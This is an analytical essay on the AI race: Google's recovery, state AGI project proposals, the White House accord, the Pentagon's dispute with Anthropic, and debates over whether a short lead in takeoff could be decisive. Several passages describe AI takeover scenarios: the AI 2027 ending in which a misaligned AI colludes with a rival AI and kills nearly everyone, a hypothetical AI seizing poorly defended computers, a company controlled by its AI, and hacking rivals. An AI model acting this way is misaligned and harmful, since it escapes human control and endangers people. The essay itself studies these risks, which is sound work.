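### Google since 2017

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. According to Kan and colleagues, DeepMind had a chatbot a year earlier, but Google blocked its release for fear of disrupting its main business. Google's five-year head start in research was therefore of little use.

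Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared, and needed about three years to catch up. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Google's Gemini 3 overtook every rival in November 2025, and that OpenAI then declared its own code red. Google did not stay ahead for long. In May 2026 it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, but it missed that date and another in July, and by August it had quietly dropped the model. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had failed to prioritize coding.

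Google lost people as well as time because of the delays. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Staff told Nolan that some colleagues were moving to companies that had not yet gone public, hoping to become rich when they did. Google can pay large bonuses, but it can't offer shares that might multiply in value like a young company's.

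On 5 August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control to Kavukcuoglu. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu said the laboratory had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Two days later, Kan and colleagues put Google's chance of ever having the best model again at basically zero, because they thought its culture was too slow and timid to change.

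Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index at the end of September, scoring 23 points higher than Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon took first place outright on 28 October (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Faisal counted four Gemini 4 models released by Google between 13 October and 18 November (*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

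The change of management can't explain all of this, because Google said it had begun training Gemini 4 before the change. Compute probably explains more. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google attributed Argon's unusually high score to extra compute and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up from AI in its research. That is hard to reconcile with what Kavukcuoglu said a month later about recursive self-improvement. Even if AI did speed up the research, the recovery fits the argument for size, because running AI researchers takes compute too.

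The recovery was also modest. Carbon led by only one or two points, and at first Google let only selected users try it. Developers told Huxiu that it generated text two to four times more slowly than its predecessor. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead again.

### xAI and Meta

xAI is the best example of speed in construction. In 2024 it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days by its own account, and then doubled the number of chips in another 92. Projects of that size usually take years. The company saved time partly by running gas turbines on the site before it had air-pollution permits for them. It relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, which environmental groups disputed. Fewer approvals can mean that a company's neighbours bear some of the risk.

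Fast construction and a great many chips helped xAI catch up. Its Grok 4 model briefly led the Artificial Analysis index in 2025, two years after the company's founding. But xAI did not lead the index in any of the 2026 months listed above, even though its parent company owns the still larger Colossus 2.

Meta had money, chips and billions of users, and still fell behind. Its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Within three months, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. By August 2026, Kan and colleagues rated Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 above Google's best released model. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1659 on a test of professional knowledge work, against 1609 for Gemini 4 Carbon, although Carbon was ahead on the overall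 index.

Zuckerberg could do this quickly because he controls a majority of Meta's votes. A large firm with one decisive owner may move faster than a smaller one with several competing factions. Meta took a little over a year to recover, while Google took three years the first time and about six months the second. Slow decisions have not yet eliminated a large firm from the race, but a rival could build AGI first during a delay that long.

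### The case for a state project

A government has more money than any company and can compel people to cooperate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, is mainly a forecast, but it also argues that no other arrangement would be safe.

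Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would be a decisive military technology, so even a few months' lead might matter. He thinks private companies could not protect it from Chinese spies, because that would require intelligence agencies, constant monitoring of staff and guarded data centres. He also thinks a chief executive should not control something so powerful without the checks that apply to an army. Somebody would have to decide when to delay a training run for safety while a rival was catching up, and he would rather a government did so than a group of competing start-ups.

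Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily rather than be seized outright by the government. They might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or join a venture with the government and the big cloud providers. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

The chapter concedes that the government would start late and clumsily, as it did with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. That effort produced a bomb in less than four years, which shows that a government can start slowly and still build quickly.

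In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but can't bind it, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Private firms would still build the technology. The government would fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies the highest priority. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as part of a growing call for the state to secure AI research, and asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

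The Genesis Mission is the closest existing equivalent to a government project to build AGI. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train AI models for research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies agreed to take part. But building AGI is not one of the order's goals, and the companies continue to develop their best models themselves.

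Aschenbrenner predicted that frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, would be one of the triggers pushing Washington towards taking control. This trigger arguably occurred in 2026, when models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests, but the government responded with a voluntary agreement. That response counts against his forecast, though it has until 2028 to come true.

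*Situational Awareness* may also have made a state project more likely. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such writing helps create the dangerous race it claims only to describe, because it leads officials to see AI as a matter of national defence. This is a fair criticism of the likely influence of such writing, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong, because a forecast can be correct even if it helps cause what it predicts.

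### Obstacles to a government project

A government that wanted to build AGI itself would first have to hire people who know how. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out below $200,000 a year, while companies offer their best researchers many times that, often in shares. US security clearances can take many months and generally go only to citizens, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers in American laboratories. Aschenbrenner's plan would also subject staff to constant monitoring and limit their freedom to leave.

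Some researchers would refuse to join a project under military direction. In April 2026, Google signed a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, urged the company to reconsider, Nolan reports. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the contract, and a group of London staff began campaigning for a union. If a project put those researchers under military direction, more of them would probably leave.

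The data centres also belong to private companies. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or less than $50 billion in today's money, and Alphabet now spends more than that on capital projects in a single quarter. The government could find the money but would have to spend it through public procurement, with competitive bids, appeals from losing bidders and yearly budgets. No company owned a rival bomb laboratory in 1942, but a government starting from scratch today would compete with several companies that already had years of experience and hundreds of thousands of chips.

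In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years it can take Congress to act. This slowness is a strong reason to doubt that a government will design and train the first AGI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a government will control it, because a state can take over or direct a project that a company has already built.

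### Contracts, the White House accord and the Pentagon dispute

The US government already influences the companies without owning them. It is a customer of most of them, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed agreements for classified use similar to Google's. In August 2026 the White House was also planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, Siegler notes.

Amodei wants to go further, and the proposal Anthropic published alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Testers would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Companies would still own and build the models, and the power to block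 a release would not by itself stop a company from building AGI and using it internally.

The government settled for much less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that this short document calls for. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into outside systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

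The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text acknowledges that laws might eventually follow. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. The accord adds some approval steps at every signatory, so it could slow all of them a little, but it gives the government no say over who builds AGI or how quickly.

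The Pentagon treated Anthropic much more harshly. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected a contract that allowed any lawful use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems, and ordered the armed forces to stop using its products.

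The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

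That reasoning could apply to every AI developer, since they can all influence their own models. Taken to its conclusion, it favours government control of any AI the military depends on. But the designation only took away a customer. Anthropic kept its researchers, chips and models, and had the highest-ranked public model in November. To stop Anthropic from building AGI, or to take the AGI over, the government would have to use a power like the one Hegseth threatened to invoke.

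### Merging Western efforts into one project

If the government stepped in, it could merge the Western laboratories or leave them to compete under closer supervision. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, weighs the arguments on both sides and concludes, very tentatively, that merging would probably do more harm than good.

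A single project would end the race between Western companies, which gives each of them a reason to neglect safety. It would also pool their chips. If this doubled a six-month American lead over China, for example, the project could pause for six months to make its AI safer and still be six months ahead. It might also be easier to guard, because there would be fewer security systems to attack and the intelligence agencies could concentrate on one organisation.

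Each of these benefits could shrink or disappear. China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal from the American one. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to approve a pause. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. And regulation could restrain a race between companies without merging them.

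A merged project might also be slow. Forethought expects it to have more bureaucracy and less innovation. Google's recent history suggests how this could happen. Its AI teams built overlapping products and fought over chips even though they worked for the same company. Merging OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would combine several such organisations, with different methods and leaders who distrust one another. Some people who fear AGI would welcome the delay, but it would defeat the purpose of a project meant to beat China.

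Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would hold too much power. With no competitor, the project would have little reason to sell its best systems to anyone else, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing. Someone could more easily give the AI a hidden loyalty to one person or group, and use it to seize control of the state. *AI centralization and the One Ring* also argues against a single project, though it is deliberately one-sided and admits that many projects could make safety standards harder to agree on.

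Aschenbrenner thinks private control is the greater danger. He argues that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas the American state has been restrained for centuries by courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. But Amodei points out that a fully automated army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would be likely to question. The choice between one project and several therefore depends partly on whether these checks would still work once AI had replaced many of the people who enforce them.

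The design of a merged project would matter a great deal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and proposes seven features to make this safer. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. A stricter version would limit the central project to training the basic models and ban it from selling services or lobbying. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* considers sharing control among countries and includes a draft treaty. Under any of these designs, overseers would have to enforce the project's limits after it became more powerful than any company. Forethought had not seen a plan that looked robust enough to ensure this.

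## The view that a lead of months would be decisive

Aschenbrenner wants the government to control superintelligence partly because he thinks a lead of a few months could decide who holds power. Leads of that length have mattered little so far. Even though Google took about three years to catch up with ChatGPT, OpenAI gained no lasting power over Google. People who expect a future lead to be decisive think AI would be doing the research by then, so the leader could improve its AI enormously before anyone else reached the same stage.

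### Takeoff speed and the usual lag between rivals

Bostrom's argument that a fast takeoff favours a single winner depends on the usual gap between the first project and the second. He thinks the leader in a strategically important technology is typically a few months to a few years ahead of its closest rival. If takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before the second begins its own. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. A takeoff of months or years could have either result.

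For example, suppose the second project stays six months behind the first. If takeoff lasts a week, the second project will have only roughly human-level AI for nearly all of the six months after the first finishes. If takeoff lasts two years, the second project will already be three-quarters of the way through when the first finishes.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a lead of months could give the first project enough time to stop its competitors and establish a "singleton", his term for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. The project could do this without better staff or more money than its rivals if it started its takeoff early enough.

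### Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden takeoff

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM", meaning that it would improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson expected a gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution.

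Computers help engineers design better computers, yet no country or company has used this to take over the world, which seems to count against Yudkowsky's view. In *Total Nano Domination* (2008), he explains this by the computer industry's dependence on trade. A company with better software still has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility, and it can't improve either itself. Its advantage compounds only through the work it does in-house. A project that could make its own equipment and researchers would not have this limit.

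Yudkowsky first considers nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that build things, including copies of themselves, out of atoms. Suppose 100 groups are trying to make such machines and one succeeds a week before the others. He argues that a week's lead would not be decisive, even though some machines of this kind could spread across the Earth in two days, by one calculation he cites. The group would still have to design and debug weapons or some other means of control. Its rivals would probably also have machines that could make most of their own parts, because the ability to self-replicate would develop gradually.

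A much shorter lead might be enough if the new technology could do research. Yudkowsky imagines a race to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, in a world where nanotechnology has made computers extremely fast. One team succeeds a day before the others. Its copies think 10,000 times as fast as people, so they do about a year of work in the first hour. They use that work to increase their speed to 100,000 times human speed, and do about ten years of work in the second hour. In another version the lead is fifty minutes, which gives the copies about a year of thinking time at 10,000 times human speed.

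Yudkowsky says he doesn't believe in this particular future, but he uses it to argue that races become less stable as projects do more of the improvement themselves. The example also depends heavily on hardware. He concedes that copies running at a hundredth of human speed would give their owners no special advantage.

His *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explains why he expects AI to improve suddenly. He compares research to investment. A bond that pays a fixed amount adds the same sum each year, while reinvested payments grow exponentially. Human researchers have made roughly exponential progress even though their brains have stayed the same. If an AI doing research could also improve itself, Yudkowsky argues, progress should either fizzle out or accelerate dramatically. He thinks steady progress is unlikely because it would require improvements to become harder to find at exactly the right rate.

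Extra hardware could also speed up a slow process of self-improvement. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that would need fifty years to make the changes it has planned for itself, but then rents far more computing power or takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much compute made it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also have a bigger effect, because the AI would be running on much more hardware.

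The claim that progress must either fizzle or explode is less well supported than it sounds. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's growth equation allows any rate of growth, with no sharp line between slow and fast. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can calculate how fast takeoff would be. His later report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, still treats the returns from reinvesting intelligence as an open problem.

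In *What I Think If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky says his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years rather than hours. Hanson objected that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

For a lead of months to be decisive, the leader's improvements would also have to not spread to its rivals. Yudkowsky, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), argues that AIs with different designs could not easily share what they learn. Two AIs that saw an apple for the first time would each form their own internal concept of it, as if in different languages. Improvements to one AI's code would be similarly hard to fit into another's. Hanson disagreed most strongly with this point, because he expected common standards and leaks to keep projects close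 together.

This part of the argument is much weaker now. Yudkowsky based it on the AI research of 2008, when projects used incompatible designs, and he acknowledged that a drastic change in that situation would weaken it. Nearly all of today's leading developers use the transformer, and distillation lets a company learn from a rival's model without understanding its internal concepts. Improvements now stay inside one company more because of secrecy than because of incompatible designs.

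### How a fixed lead can become a large gap

The capability gap produced by a fixed lead depends on how quickly AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers follow the same path three months apart, and that A measures how good each developer's AI is at research. If A doubles every year, the leader's AI is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as the follower's. If A doubles every month, it is 2³, or 8, times as capable. The ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does.

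The ratio grows if the doubling time keeps getting shorter. A simple formula for this is dA/dt = kA², where t is time and k is a constant. A is squared because better AI makes discoveries faster and each discovery improves the AI by a percentage of its existing ability. Under this formula, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and A becomes infinite on a particular date, T.

At time t, the leader's capability is 1/(k(T − t)). The follower's curve reaches infinity later by the length of the lead, L, so its capability is 1/(k(T + L − t)). Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio between them:

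(T + L − t)/(T − t)

With a lead of three months, the ratio changes as follows.

| Time left before T | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 4 times |
| 1 week | about 14 times |
| 1 day | about 92 times |

The leader's AI becomes twice as capable as the follower's when the time left before T equals the lead. Even a one-week lead would produce this gap, but not until a week before T. For most of the period the two developers would look almost level, so small gaps between today's models don't rule out a very large gap later.

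No real system could follow the formula all the way to T. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, and making more chips takes factories, electricity and time. Experiments also take time to run, however quickly an AI thinks of them. Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits on hardware and on how fast anyone can make more of it, but he thinks they are so far above human ability that they would not prevent a sudden takeoff.

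But a reader of *Total Nano Domination* pointed out that if intelligence has an upper bound, a 30-minute head start only means reaching it 30 minutes earlier. Suppose the leader in the calculation reaches the bound one week before T, when its AI is 52 times as capable as it was a year before T and 14 times as capable as the follower's. Six and a half weeks later, its AI is 7.5 times as capable as the follower's, and three months after the leader reached the bound, the two are level.

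The leader would therefore have three months to use its advantage. Another reader replied that even a fairly weak AI might break into its rivals' computers in that time. If so, whether a lead is decisive depends more on what the leader can do before the follower catches up than on how large the gap in capability becomes.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how a short lead might become important. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to develop better AI. In early 2026, its research on algorithms runs 50% faster than it would with people alone, and by the autumn of 2027 it runs about 50 times as fast. China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and by October 2027 the leading Chinese project, DeepCent, is about two months behind.

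At 50 times the old pace, two months of work on algorithms equals more than eight years of earlier work. OpenBrain then finds signs that its newest AI does not share the company's aims. The company and the government must decide whether to slow down and investigate, at the risk of losing their lead.

The scenario has two endings. In one, the Americans treat their two-month lead as a reason to ignore a warning and keep going. Their AI strikes a bargain with the Chinese AI, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, the United States pools its companies' chips, slows down long enough to build a safer AI, and uses its lead to negotiate with China from a stronger position. The lead does not produce a simple American conquest of China in either ending.

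In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave about 2030 as his central estimate for AGI. The following month, his group published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its old model had. These later dates do not by themselves weaken the argument about leads, which depends on how fast AI improves once it does most of the research.

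Kokotajlo's group has also proposed a way to avoid the race. *AI 2040*, which he discussed in an interview with Lawfare, is a plan for delaying superintelligence in which the United States and China are extremely open about their AI research, which would make a secret lead much harder to build. The proposal makes most sense for someone who still thinks such a lead would be dangerous.

### Decisive leads in a slow takeoff

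Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if takeoff was slow. He reasoned that if change came ten to a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to three years would be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

He compares armies and aircraft about 30 years apart, as well as warships. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, giving it roughly a 90% chance of victory. A fighter plane could have shot down fighters from 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He argues that any of the great powers of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not been in the way.

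The German example is less convincing than it looks, because Germany's tanks and aircraft needed fuel, steel and spare parts in quantities that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. A German army sent back in time might have won its first battles and then run out of fuel. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an advanced computer is worth much less without the economy that supports it.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how one project could get far enough ahead. Each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish or hoard them. Every project can use all the published ideas as well as its own. The project with the most hoarded ideas can therefore use more ideas than any other, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total. If having more ideas speeds up discovery, that project's hoard grows faster than anyone else's.

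Ideas can escape through leaks, spying or sales. Kokotajlo expected AI to speed up research much more than spying, because spies are people who have to infiltrate human organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo also expected investors or governments to support a project for years while it kept its best work to itself. DeepMind's parent company was then still funding it despite losses of roughly a billion dollars a year.

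Early in the Industrial Revolution, Britain passed laws to keep new technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks a single AI project could keep its secrets much more easily than a whole economy could, and would need to keep them for only a few years.

Events since 2019 have supported Kokotajlo's claims about hoarding more than his claims about leaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their strongest models in-house while selling access to weaker ones, so they haven't had to choose between secrecy and revenue. But Kokotajlo later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably penetrated those companies already. If so, a leader might lose its best ideas, or the model itself, long before its lead became decisive.

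His numbers also need correcting. In his sketch of a slow takeoff, the leading companies "go quiet" while one of them is a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months. He compares this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But if progress is ten to a hundred times faster, six months equals 5 to 50 years of progress at the historical pace. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster for six months to match the 30 years he considers enough.

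### Kokotajlo's "big mistake"

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew a central part of the argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, so the follower is three years behind. If everyone begins to work ten times as fast, the follower gains 100 ideas a year and needs less than four months to catch up on those 30. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to hoard 300 ideas instead of 30.

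How far the leading project could get ahead depends on how much of its progress comes from its own work. If every project hoards all its ideas, Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

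The formula in the earlier calculation ignores the effect of shared progress because it keeps the lead, L, fixed. If everyone's progress comes mainly from public research, L shrinks as progress speeds up. For example, if the doubling time fell from a year to a month, the lead might fall in proportion, from three months to about a week. The leader's AI would then still be only 1.19 times as capable as the follower's.

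Kokotajlo still thinks a lead of 0.3 to three years would be enough during a slow takeoff, and that such leads are reasonably common. But he no longer thinks the leader would have a good chance of keeping one. If the leader produced only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century. In a reply to a reader, he said the correction led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion.

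A decisive lead remains plausible if one project does much of the important research. Kokotajlo suggests that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. If a company's own AI made most of its discoveries and the company kept them secret, public research would do less to help its rivals catch up. People disagree about whether research is already accelerating in this way, but the question has become even more important to the slow-takeoff argument since Kokotajlo's correction.

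A company might also gain power without fighting a war. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, all made more effective by AI. He usually assumed the company's AI had already taken control of the company.

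Kokotajlo has cited the precedent of Hernán Cortés, who arrived in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and within three years ruled a region whose army had been far larger than his. Better weapons were only part of the reason he won. He also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox devastated his opponents. The example supports Kokotajlo's claim that a small group can win by exploiting divisions in a larger society, but it doesn't show how large a lead in AI a company would need to do the same.

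### From better AI to weapons and industry

Proponents of this view most need to explain how better AI would give one country power over others. Aschenbrenner's explanation is military research. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could achieve a century of military progress in less than a decade. Even a lead of one to three years, he argues, would give one side weapons the other could not resist, and a few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

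Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with at least as many troops, tanks and guns as the American-led coalition. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had 20,000 to 50,000 dead. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to give an even greater advantage, enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could use them. That last claim is the most contested part of his argument.

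The Gulf War is strong evidence for the value of better weapons, but weaker evidence for the value of better AI. The coalition already had large numbers of these weapons and crews who knew how to use them. The designs alone would have helped it very little on the battlefield in 1991. Winning a battle is also far from dominating a country. The United States had an enormous technological advantage over the Taliban, who still returned to power after twenty years of war.

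Aschenbrenner also values a lead because it would give the United States time to pause and make its AI safe. But a rival can catch up during the pause, so using the lead this way could reduce the military advantage it gives. Theft could also erase the lead. Aschenbrenner warns that China might steal a model able to automate AI research and begin its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution.

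Yudkowsky recognised in 2008 that a better design is not enough without the means to manufacture it. If someone had sent a modern computer back to 1950, he argued, even the Soviet Union probably couldn't have used it to take over the world, because nobody had the chip factories needed to make more. A machine that could manufacture almost anything, together with a library of weapon designs, would be far more dangerous because its owner wouldn't need the rest of the world's factories. But the owner might still fail, he wrote, if developing and deploying new weapons took too long.

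*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes questions for judging any such route to power, including what materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the AI, and what could stop it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons need a laboratory, while cyberweapons need only a computer.

By these tests, hacking is the most plausible way to exploit a lead of months. It needs no new factories, and AI models from several companies have already broken into real systems. An attack that disabled an enemy's communications or weapons could have immediate military effects. But the enemy could repair its computers, disconnect the most important ones or fall back on older equipment. The attacker would have to turn a temporary advantage into lasting control before the enemy recovered.

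Aschenbrenner's other routes would take longer. An army of drones needs motors, batteries and explosives, and tracking every enemy submarine would require sensors across the oceans. He also expects robots to build factories that produce more robots, until the leader's economy dwarfs those of its rivals. He allows up to a decade for this, so this route fits a lead of years much better than one of months.

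The leader would also depend on other countries at first. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the most advanced machines for making them come from the Netherlands. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. A leader that could replace these suppliers with its own factories would no longer depend on them, but building the factories would take time even if AI designed them instantly.

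xAI took 122 days to build its first Colossus data centre, about a month longer than a three-month lead would last. That was exceptionally fast, and xAI could buy the chips and other equipment from existing suppliers. New kinds of weapons would also need new production lines and testing. A leader with only three months would therefore have to rely mainly on software at first. Its best chance might be to sabotage its rivals' AI projects to lengthen its lead, then use the extra time to build weapons and factories.

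## The view that rivals catch up before a lead matters

To gain lasting power, a leader would have to put its better AI to use before anyone else had AI as good. Many economists, political scientists and computer scientists doubt that a few months, or even a few years, would be enough. Some expect rivals to copy or rediscover the leader's advances almost as fast as it makes them. Others think armies and economies would take so long to adopt new AI that rivals would catch up first.

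### Innovation across many projects

In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson doubted that one small team could outgrow the rest of the world. He thought most progress came from many small improvements by different people, who sell them, publish them or let them leak. A project that worked alone would have to do without these improvements. Britain, for example, could not keep its early industrial technology at home. Belgium, Germany and the United States soon had their own factories, often with the help of British machines and mechanics.

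Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. Even the mediocre version would be valuable, so many companies would want one. The first company to get the excellent version would then face rivals who already had something nearly as good, in a world already changing much faster than today's.

Human evolution seems to show that a small difference can matter enormously. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans build computers. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so large and easy improvements went unused until selection began to favour them. AI developers, by contrast, constantly look for useful improvements and should find the easy ones early. But companies can miss large improvements too.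 Google invented the transformer but left OpenAI to build ChatGPT with it.

In Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas, a leader can pull ahead without discovering more than everyone else combined. If one project makes 10% of the world's useful discoveries and keeps them secret while everyone else publishes, it can use every discovery and its rivals can use 90% of them. If discoveries come at a steady rate, the rivals will be one year behind after ten years, or five years behind if the project makes half of all discoveries. Distributed innovation therefore keeps rivals close only while no single project does a large share of the research.

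The rivals could also stop sharing with the leader. In the first example, the project would then have only its own tenth of the new discoveries and would soon fall behind. Kokotajlo thinks a coalition to share AI research would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because the research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be another project, which might gain a decisive advantage. His point about talented people would matter less once AI did most of the research.

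In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody could keep the important discoveries secret, because the world has hundreds of thousands of AI specialists, and they work for private companies rather than government laboratories. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect countries to keep roughly level, and estimated in May 2025 that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind. But very few AI specialists know how a leading company's best unreleased model works, so their total number exaggerates how hard it is to keep a secret.

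Automated research would weaken the argument from distributed innovation. Human researchers work in many countries and take what they know to new employers, whereas AI researchers would run wherever the chips were and would not take knowledge to a rival. If one company owned most of the chips, it could do most of the world's research and publish none of it. Several companies now have very large numbers of chips, so one of them could reach that position only by outspending the others for years or by merging with them.

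### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of strategically important technology races in the twentieth century. Three of them are shown here, with the months added.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
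| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |

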